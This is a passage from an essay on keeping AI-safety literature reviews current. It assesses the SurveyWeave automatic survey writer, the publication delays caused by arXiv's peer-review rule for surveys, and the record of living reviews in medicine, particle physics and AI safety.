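Zhang and colleagues compared SurveyWeave with other automatic systems on 36 topics. They used human-written surveys only as reference material and did not score any, so their results can't show whether SurveyWeave writes better or worse than people do. For each topic, AI agents read one to five human-written surveys and drew up checklists of what a newcomer should learn. Language models then graded each machine-written survey against the checklists, checked a sample of 120 claims against the cited papers, and rated qualities such as clarity and insight.

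The table gives the main results for SurveyWeave and three other systems. SurveyForge is an earlier survey writer. Codex is OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, which had to find its own sources on the web. TargetedRAG is a single request to GPT-6.1 Sol with 300 abstracts attached. The first four columns are scored out of 100. The fifth is scored out of 5 and comes from a separate evaluation with a different model as the judge.

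| System | Evidence | Coverage | New insight | Overall | Second judge | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurveyWeave | 97.7 | 92.5 | 78.0 | 87.5 | 4.58 | $27.82 |
| SurveyForge | 91.7 | 87.9 | 84.5 | 81.3 | 4.05 | $7.60 |
| TargetedRAG | 95.1 | 84.4 | 74.3 | 81.1 | 4.51 | $0.40 |
| Codex | 83.1 | 89.5 | 76.4 | 79.9 | 4.51 | $1.05 |

SurveyWeave's overall lead over SurveyForge comes partly from its figures and tables. SurveyForge produces none, and excluding that item narrows the gap from about six points to three. The model that wrote the surveys also rated them for insight and clarity. The second judge, the Chinese model Qwen3.5, scored SurveyWeave only 0.07 points above TargetedRAG, which did better on 14 of the 36 topics. TargetedRAG benefited from SurveyWeave's search, which supplied its 300 abstracts. Even so, finding the right papers may account for much of the surveys' quality,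 and the elaborate writing process for less of it than its price suggests.

The evaluation is least informative about the qualities that distinguish a good review from a competent summary. All six systems that Zhang and colleagues ran scored at least 97 on both critical appraisal of the research and proposing a research agenda. Even a single request to a model got full marks, so the test can't be measuring much. SurveyForge, which worked from titles and abstracts, also beat SurveyWeave on new insight, although SurveyWeave could read the papers in full. Perhaps reading them added no insight, but it seems more likely that the judge rewarded something else.

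The fact check mostly leaves out conclusions that the survey itself draws from several findings. Newcomers to a field rely heavily on those conclusions and cannot test them. Similarly, the coverage score uses a checklist made from existing surveys, so a survey earns no credit for noticing something they all missed.

Three of the researchers behind SurveyWeave also rated 25 of its surveys, knowing that SurveyWeave had produced them, and gave them an average of 4.28 out of 5. On their scale, a 4 meant a survey that was accurate and well organised but mostly summarised papers "without much insight".

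The 36 test topics included prompt injection but did not cover AI safety as a field. SurveyWeave cites only works in its database, which consists mainly of papers from four arXiv categories. A SurveyWeave survey of alignment research would therefore leave out most of what researchers publish only on forums and company websites.

### What the rule costs in time

If arXiv had introduced its rule two years earlier, three of the best-known reviews in AI safety would have appeared there later than they did. TMLR went on to publish all three, so the time between each preprint and its journal version is a rough estimate of the delay.

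| Review | First posted | Journal version | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bereska and Gavves | April 2024 | August 2024 | About 4 months |
| Anwar and colleagues | April 2024 | September 2024 | About 5 months |
| Sharkey and colleagues | January 2025 | September 2025 | About 8 months |

The average wait is between five and six months. The date for Bereska and Gavves is that of their final revision, and the other two are publication dates. Since the rule requires only acceptance, the waits might have been a few weeks shorter. Authors whose first choice of journal rejected them would have waited longer.

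A five-month delay matters little for a medical review that stays current for five years, but these reviews aged much faster. Google DeepMind's negative results on sparse autoencoders came out 11 months after Bereska and Gavves first posted their hopeful account of the method. A four-month wait would have used up more than a third of that time. Sharkey and colleagues' warnings about the method were more useful to readers, and under the rule they would have appeared six months after DeepMind's results instead of two months before.

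Delaying the arXiv posting from April to September 2024 would have done less harm to Anwar and colleagues' 200 questions, since nearly all of them were still as good in September. But their remark on what ChatGPT cost in different languages would have been out of date before anyone could read it on arXiv.

The delay is partly offset because authors keep revising while they wait, as Bereska and Gavves did. People who found their paper in 2025 got the revised text and lost nothing. The rule takes away only the early months of access, when most readers already work on the subject and a few are newcomers who happen to arrive at the right time.

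It is unclear how the survey by Barez and colleagues, which appeared a year after the rule, met it. They can hardly have spent eight months in peer review after finishing the text, because it covers methods up to mid-2026 and came out in November. They may have found a journal with fast review, added the latest work during revision, or published outside arXiv's computer science category. The survey's date doesn't show whether it was refereed, so a newcomer would need to check whether it names a journal or conference.

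### Is the trade worth it?

The strongest argument for the rule is that newcomers are least able to recognise an empty survey. A specialist can see within a page that a review has copied its categories from an earlier one, but a student who finds six surveys of the same topic can't, and may choose the newest. If peer review removes four of the six, the student is better off even if it delays the other two.

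How much referees would catch depends on how hard they look. Lin and colleagues suggest that they check a few references at random. If a fraction f of the references are false and a referee checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one is about

1 − (1 − f)^k.

If one reference in twenty is invented, a referee who checks ten will miss the problem 60% of the time. Checking thirty lowers that to about 21%, but few referees will check that many for a survey with several hundred references.

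Finding a venue to review a survey can also be hard. Lin and colleagues observe that few machine-learning conferences welcome surveys, and many journals limit the number of pages or references. The main text of Barez and colleagues' paper is well over a hundred pages long. A rule that requires peer review for every survey will therefore keep out some careful ones that no suitable venue would take.

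The delay probably hurts early-career authors the most, although nobody seems to have measured this. Doctoral students often turn a year of reading in a field into a survey, and they may be applying for jobs before a journal reaches a decision, while an established professor can wait. Someone from another discipline also has to find an endorser in a field where they may know nobody.

The biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026) objects to arXiv's whole direction. In a post that an AI model organised from her notes and she then revised, she argues that even champions of open science are building journals by accident, and that volunteer moderators' time now determines how much research becomes public each month. That fairly describes the new limits. But arXiv has to use those volunteers or pay for others, and she accepts that 9,000 support tickets in a month are a real burden.

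Authors who can't or won't wait can post their reviews elsewhere. Stanford Libraries responded to the rule by inviting Stanford authors to deposit their reviews in the university's repository, which gives each one a permanent identifier so that others can cite it. Researchers without such a library can use a blog, and in AI safety many would have posted on a forum or a company website anyway. Their colleagues will still find the review there, but an outsider who starts by searching arXiv probably won't.

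## Living reviews in medicine, physics and AI safety

Posting a review sooner gets it to readers while it is current, but it still goes out of date. The obvious remedy is to keep revising it. Medical researchers have tried continual revision for years and have counted how often it works. Particle physicists maintained a public reading list on machine learning for about six years, and people in AI safety have made a few similar attempts.

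### How a living systematic review works

Elliott and colleagues (2014), in *Living Systematic Reviews*, proposed the format because medical reviews were falling too far behind the evidence, and they wanted to keep the rigour of an ordinary systematic review. Elliott, Synnot and colleagues (2017), in *Living systematic review*, later hypothesised that continual updating would make reviews more current and more valid, with "feasible resource requirements over time". Most of the trouble has come from the resource requirements.

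The most detailed instructions for living reviews come from Cochrane (2019), an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical treatments. Cochrane treats "living" as a way of updating a review, so a review can start or stop being updated this way. It recommends living reviews only when people need the answer for a decision, the existing evidence is uncertain, and studies that could change the conclusion are expected. Much of AI safety would meet all three conditions.

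A team starts a living review with an ordinary, up-to-date systematic review. Every month it then searches at least three databases of medical papers and two registries of clinical trials. An information specialist removes the duplicates, and two or more authors screen what is left. Software that recognises randomised trials can cut the number of records by around 30%.

If the search finds nothing new, an editor enters its date in a "What's New" table attached to the review. If it finds new studies that probably won't change the findings, the table gives the number waiting for inclusion. If the new studies probably will change the findings, the table carries a notice that an update is coming, and the team redoes the analysis and sends a new version to referees while the monthly searches continue. Teams that expect many new studies can instead publish on a fixed schedule, such as every four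 months. Each team has to choose its rule in advance, though Cochrane admits that nobody has established how large a change in the results should trigger a new version.

Every version gets its own permanent identifier, so readers can cite the exact text they used. But this spreads authors' citations across several versions.

Teams also decide at the outset when they will stop updating a review. They may stop because the question no longer matters, the answer has become reasonably certain, or little new research is being published. Cochrane asks teams to consider once a year whether to stop and, if they do, to make a final update and tell readers that the review is no longer living.

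A narrative review could easily include the same kind of table. Once someone has done the search, it takes a few minutes to write a line giving the date of the last search and the number of important papers not yet covered, and readers then don't have to guess the cutoff from the bibliography.

### Medicine's record

*Feasibility and acceptability of living systematic reviews* (Millard, Synnot and colleagues, 2019) followed six teams that piloted living systematic reviews in 2017 and 2018. The teams screened between three and 300 records a month, and their authors spent between five minutes and 32 hours a month on the work. Participants were enthusiastic and thought the method was feasible, but worried about who would support it in the long term. Five of the six reviews had some funding for staff.

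Only one of the six teams formally republished its review during the pilot. Some of the others had little to add, but the team reviewing the neurological effects of the Zika virus found 96 new studies in addition to its original 101 and had not published a new version when the pilot ended.

The COVID-19 pandemic tested living reviews on a much larger scale. Fok and colleagues cite an analysis of 97 living systematic reviews on COVID-19 published by November 2022, which found that only 34 (35%) had been updated even once. Some were too new to need an update, but even among the 22 that first appeared in the first half of 2021, well over a year before the count, only seven had been updated. Reviews from the first half of 2020 had done better, with seven of nine updated.

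The researchers who made this count also ran a living review of the share of infected people who never develop symptoms. Early versions gave a single overall percentage. The researchers expected the studies to converge as more came in, but the results varied more with each update. The fifth and sixth versions gave no overall estimate because the researchers now thought it wrong to calculate one.

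Teams also tend to stop updating living reviews without announcing it. *The life and death of living systematic reviews* (2023) reports a median of two versions per review. Teams that published updates mostly kept close to their planned intervals. But of 19 reviews with a stated schedule and at least one update, eight had gone more than three times the planned interval since their latest version. None of the reviews in the study carried a notice that it had been retired. Readers therefore can't tell from the word "living" in a title whether anyone is still working on the review.

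Cochrane learned something similar from its ordinary reviews, of which it had published more than 6,000 by 2016. Garner, Hopewell and colleagues (2016) describe in *When and how to update systematic reviews* how Cochrane first planned to update each review when new evidence appeared, then every two years, and finally according to need and priority. They conclude that updating everything all the time is neither possible nor sensible. For instance, a 2001 review of rehydration salts for children with diarrhoea led the World Health Organization to recommend a new formula, which countries everywhere adopted. Updating that review would not help anyone, because the question is no longer open.

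*The epidemiology of systematic review updates* (Bastian, Doust and colleagues, 2019) followed the Cochrane reviews that had been updated in 2003 until the end of 2018. The median time to an update was three years, but by the end the median review had gone seven years without one. That is longer than the 5.5 years that the median review stayed current in Shojania and colleagues' study. Some of the reviews may not have needed updating, since editors had retracted or declared stable 13.3% of the group by 2011.

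The 2003 updates produced a major change of conclusion in only 2.8% of cases, or about five of 177 reviews. This is consistent with the findings of Shojania and colleagues, who also counted smaller changes and followed reviews for much longer. Still, most of the 2003 updates took a good deal of work and left the main conclusion unchanged. Nobody can know beforehand which reviews will change, so the best argument for Cochrane's monthly searches is that they take fairly little work and help identify which reviews are worth updating in full.

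The proportion is probably higher in AI safety. Of the three big reviews from 2024 and early 2025 discussed above, the one by Bereska and Gavves needed a major change of judgement within seven months, but three reviews are too few to estimate a rate.

### The physicists' list

*A Living Review of Machine Learning for Particle Physics* (Feickert and Nachman, 2021) describes a different kind of living review, a nearly complete list of papers sorted by topic. It briefly described each topic but barely discussed the papers themselves. Feickert and Nachman kept the list in a public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Anyone could propose an addition for a maintainer to approve. Software checked the entry and rebuilt the web page, a PDF and a file of references that physicists could load into their own papers.

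Feickert and Nachman sorted the papers by hand, because titles and abstracts often contained too little information for a program to do it. They stated that listing a paper did not endorse it. This policy saved a great deal of work, since a maintainer only had to decide whether a paper was about machine learning in particle physics and where to put it.

More than 40 people contributed, and the project outlasted most of the medical ones. *The Living Guide of Machine Learning for Particle Physics* (Krause, Winterhalder and colleagues, 2026), which includes Feickert and Nachman as co-authors, announced in August that the list was frozen as of 1 June 2026. The list had gained about 200 papers in its first year and by 2026 was gaining that many every few months. With more than 4,000 entries, it had become too much for a small team of volunteers, who were missing more and more papers.

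Its categories had also become less useful as the field grew. Some described a method, such as classification, and others a use in physics. The categories came to hold hundreds of papers with little in common, and there was still no good place for work that combined several methods. In 2023 the maintainers considered sorting every paper twice, by method and by application, but decided against it because this would have broken compatibility with the existing list and re-sorting all the papers would have taken far too long.

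Perhaps the more important reason for stopping was that readers no longer needed the list. Krause and colleagues write that search tools now find papers well enough, and that a complete list shows which papers exist but not which ones matter or why. Students wanted three to five papers to read first and a couple of good tutorials.

The replacement, the Living Guide, consists of short sections that researchers write once and sign. In each section, they recommend a few papers to start with and explain in a sentence or so why they chose each one. Each section shows the date it was last reviewed and stays unchanged until someone volunteers to revise it. The coordinators will archive a release at regular intervals, with its own identifier and list of authors.

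They hope this will fix a problem with credit. Of 318 works that cited the old list, 217 cited only the 2021 article, which never changed, and 81 cited only the web address. Neither kind of citation named the 40 contributors or showed which version of the list the writer had used.

It is too early to know whether the Guide will last. Contributors choose what to write about, so popular subjects will probably get new sections while less popular subjects keep their old sections for years. Readers will at least be able to tell from the date that a section is old.

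Accelerator physics, a neighbouring field, uses automation instead. *The new AI/ML for particle accelerators living review* (2025) announced a list of more than 187 papers that software had collected and classified, with new ones to be added automatically. In the same month, *A Living Review Pipeline for AI/ML Applications in Accelerator Physics* (2025) justified such software by arguing that static reviews go out of date within a few months. By May 2026, what appears to be the same list held more than 520 papers. One of the newest was about electrical power systems and, judging by its title, had little to do with accelerators.

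### Why an argument costs more to maintain

Krause and colleagues observe that an extra entry in a bibliography does almost no harm, whereas every choice in a curated guide implies a view of what the field is. They therefore left nuclear physics and several other areas from the old list out of the Guide, because they felt able to list papers on those subjects but not to recommend them.

A survey is even harder to maintain because its parts depend on one another. Fok and colleagues invited researchers behind 128 computing surveys to discuss this, and 11 accepted: seven doctoral students, three assistant professors and one research engineer. People who care about updating may have been more likely to accept, and most of the 11 described updates they would make rather than ones they had made. Their accounts are still the best available description of what updating a survey involves.

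For empirical updates, the interviewees would have replaced old figures and examples with better ones. Structural updates would have come later, once enough papers had accumulated. One interviewee said that a new topic would need 20 or 30 papers, not five, to justify a new section. For interpretive updates, which they considered the hardest, they would have revisited their recommendations and asked whether the field had since dealt with the problems they described.

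The interviewees were fairly confident that their categories would last for several years, which now looks optimistic for a fast-moving field. The physicists' categories were causing problems after three years, and four of the 15 headings checked in the 2026 interpretability survey had no counterpart two years earlier.

Three of the interviewees pointed out that one new paper can set off a cascade of revisions. The authors have to place it in their classification, recount the totals, redraw the charts, rewrite the text and perhaps change a conclusion. Suppose it takes a hours to read and record a paper and b hours to revise one passage. Adding m papers to a list takes

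ma

hours. If each paper affects k passages of a survey and the authors deal with the papers one at a time, they need

m(a + kb)

hours. If they save the papers up and revise each affected passage only once, they need

ma + Kb

hours, where K is the number of different passages affected. Take 12 papers that need an hour each, and passages that need half an hour each. If every paper affects five passages and there are ten such passages in all, the list takes 12 hours, the survey takes 42 hours one paper at a time, and saving them up reduces that to 17. One interviewee said he would update in bulk for just this reason. The price is that readers have to wait, so a survey that is really updated continually is the most expensive kind.

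By then the original team has usually split up, and much of the knowledge needed for an update has gone with it. Interviewees had found papers through colleagues' recommendations, which a new team would not receive. They had also made decisions that they never wrote down. One had left out papers when he suspected that their authors were publishing the same prototype twice. He called this "more like art than an algorithm", and a successor who repeated his search could not reproduce those judgments.

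Above all, researchers get no academic credit for updating a published survey. Surveys attract many citations, but the interviewees felt that only the first publication helped their careers. They did update their surveys when publication depended on it. Two recalled referees who asked for a new search because a year had passed in review, and one of these interviewees updated the survey again after a rejection so that the next referees would not find it out of date.

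### MIT's AI Risk Repository

The AI Risk Repository, the longest-running attempt at a living review in AI safety, is closer to the physicists' list than to a survey. It is a database of the risks named in other people's classifications (its first search is described in the section on *AI Safety for Everyone*). Its editors sort each risk by how it arises and by subject, using seven broad domains and 24 narrower ones. They rarely have to reconsider an old entry when they add a new one.

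Peter Slattery, Alexander Saeri and eight others wrote *The AI risk repository*, the paper behind the MIT AI Risk Repository database, and published a version in the journal *Patterns* in 2026. The repository's *Repository Update* (2025) gives the database's history but names no funder.

| Version | Date | Classifications added | Risk categories added | Months since the last version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
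| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | About 770 | – |
| 2 | December 2024 | 13 | About 300 | 4 |
| 3 | April 2025 | 9 | About 600 | 4 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 9 | About 200 | 8 |

The MIT AI Risk Repository team said in *Repository Updates* (2024) that it intended to publish an update every quarter of 2025, but it published only two. No fifth version seems to have followed, though the team has worked on related projects, including a database of ways to reduce AI risks.

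This is a better record than that of most living reviews in medicine, but the Repository has never been as current as the word "living" suggests. Version 4 was the first to include "Foundational Challenges", 20 months after Anwar and colleagues posted it. Version 4 also added a discussion paper that the British government had written for the Bletchley summit more than two years earlier. The Repository contained neither paper in the summer of 2025.

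The announcement of version 4 opens by saying that the database now holds more than 1,700 risks. Further down, the standard description of the project still gives 1,600 risks from 65 classifications. The 65 leaves out the nine new classifications, which bring the total to 74 by the team's own history. The mistake is harmless, but it shows how easily someone can update a number in one place and miss it in another, even on a single page.

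### The Longterm Wiki

The Longterm Wiki is an online reference work that covers AI safety. According to a notice on the site, it has not been actively maintained since May 2026. Its parent organization was the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small non-profit that built forecasting and estimation software.

In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, the founder says he had done most of the organisation's work himself for the past year. He felt held back by the cost of computing and was increasingly worried that powerful AI would arrive soon. He took a job in AI safety at Google DeepMind when the company offered him one, which left QURI with no full-time staff. He lists three software projects that will keep running and two that will close, but doesn't include the Wiki in either group.

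QURI's funders included the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Coefficient Giving and the Foresight Institute. They funded the organisation as a whole, so it is unclear how much of each funder's money went to the Wiki. The founder writes that QURI usually asked for much less than a million dollars but still found it difficult to raise money, partly because many funders in its community now focus on areas such as technical AI safety.

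QURI still has enough money for at least four years of servers, software upkeep and bookkeeping. But keeping a website accurate costs more than keeping it online, so a site can easily stay up for years after its last editor has left. The Wiki's notice is therefore valuable, especially since none of the living reviews in the 2023 medical study had one.

The Wiki also depended on one small organisation, which depended on one person. People who know AI safety well enough to keep a reference work current can usually find jobs doing the research instead, and those who think time is short have a strong reason to take them.

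### What AI tools can do for each kind of update

Automation could considerably change how much work living reviews take. Empirical updates are the easiest to automate. Fok and colleagues' interviewees were happy to let AI search, screen papers and recalculate totals if a person could check the results. One warned that irrelevant papers are easier to notice than missing ones. The power-systems paper in the accelerator list, for example, is irrelevant, but any reader can spot and ignore it.

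By 2026 such tools were working at a useful scale. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes a pipeline, built with a research centre at Georgetown University, that sorts more than 1,000 documents on AI governance by risk, industry and several other criteria.

If software cut the reading time in the example above from an hour per paper to six minutes, the batch of 12 papers would take about six hours instead of 17. Revising the text would take five of those six hours. AI could also help with revision by finding every passage that a new result affects. A program that compared all the numbers on a page would have caught the Repository's old total.

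Language models make structural updates partly feasible. In 2023 the physicists gave up on re-sorting their list because it would have taken too long. A language model could probably do a first sorting in an afternoon, since the list held fewer papers than SurveyWeave, the automatic survey writer, now judges for a single survey. Models are less useful for choosing the categories, as the Shallow Review found when it tried using one. The physicists already knew which categories they wanted, so their obstacle was the sorting, but a team that doesn't know will get less help from a model.

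The interviewees doubted AI could handle interpretive updates and expected its analysis to be shallow. One feared that a survey written for a machine to update would be dull to read. Another said he had learned where his field was going only by talking to other researchers, because the papers didn't cover it. The interviewees were speaking about much weaker models than today's, so their doubts aren't conclusive.

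The newer evidence is thin, however. SurveyWeave's makers gave its surveys an average rating only a little above the level they defined as accurate but without much insight. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model can recognise that a review's conclusion no longer holds. The test would be fairly easy to run. One could give a model the 2024 review by Bereska and Gavves and the following two years of papers, ask which of the review's judgements should be withdrawn, and compare its answers with the survey by Barez and colleagues. This would require a model that had not seen the later survey.

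Updating an old survey can still be worthwhile even though a machine can write a new one for $28. A reader who returns to a living review wants to know what has changed and why, and two surveys generated separately a year apart don't explain that. They may differ because the field moved or because the software chose another outline. Lin and colleagues' proposal for "dynamic live surveys" avoids this problem by keeping a record of each change, though nobody has yet shown that people would volunteer to review the changes.

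### Does updating loosen a framing or entrench it?

In practice, several things tend to preserve a review's original view of the field, even when the review changes every month.

The first is the search. Fok and colleagues' interviewees planned to reuse their old search terms, inclusion rules and categories to save work and keep the survey consistent. But new research often uses new terms. A search designed in 2024 would not have included the phrase "emergent misalignment", and might have missed much of the work on it. Cochrane asks teams to reconsider their search terms every year. It also warns that a team may have to repeat the search over the whole period if it widens the review's scope, though it can narrow the scope at any time by leaving material out.

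The cost of changing the categories also rises with every paper. One interviewee described having to reread all his papers each time he added a new question to his analysis. In a review that grows by r papers a year, and where re-sorting a paper takes c hours, changing the categories after t years takes about

crt

hours. It is therefore cheapest to change them at the start, when the authors know least about how the field will develop. AI makes c much smaller, which may be its most valuable contribution here. It does nothing about the links, citations and habits that have grown up around the old headings.

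Open contributions bring in other views. The physicists found that more than 40 contributors gave their list wider coverage than any small team could have managed. But those contributors mostly added papers to an existing structure, and when that structure failed, the maintainers had to replace it with a new resource. MIT's Repository collects classifications by many authors with different ideas about AI risk, then sorts them into its own domains.

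Reviews published in separate editions have changed their framing more readily. The Shallow Review redrew its map of the field in 2025, and Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope of their second edition. Neither team had to keep an existing page working during the change. These are only two cases, and both teams had strong views about what to change. Still, they suggest that a review of an AI safety subfield should update its evidence frequently, as Cochrane's table and the report's Key Updates do, and publish a new edition every year or two. The editors of each new edition, preferably not all the same people as before, should be free to discard the old headings.
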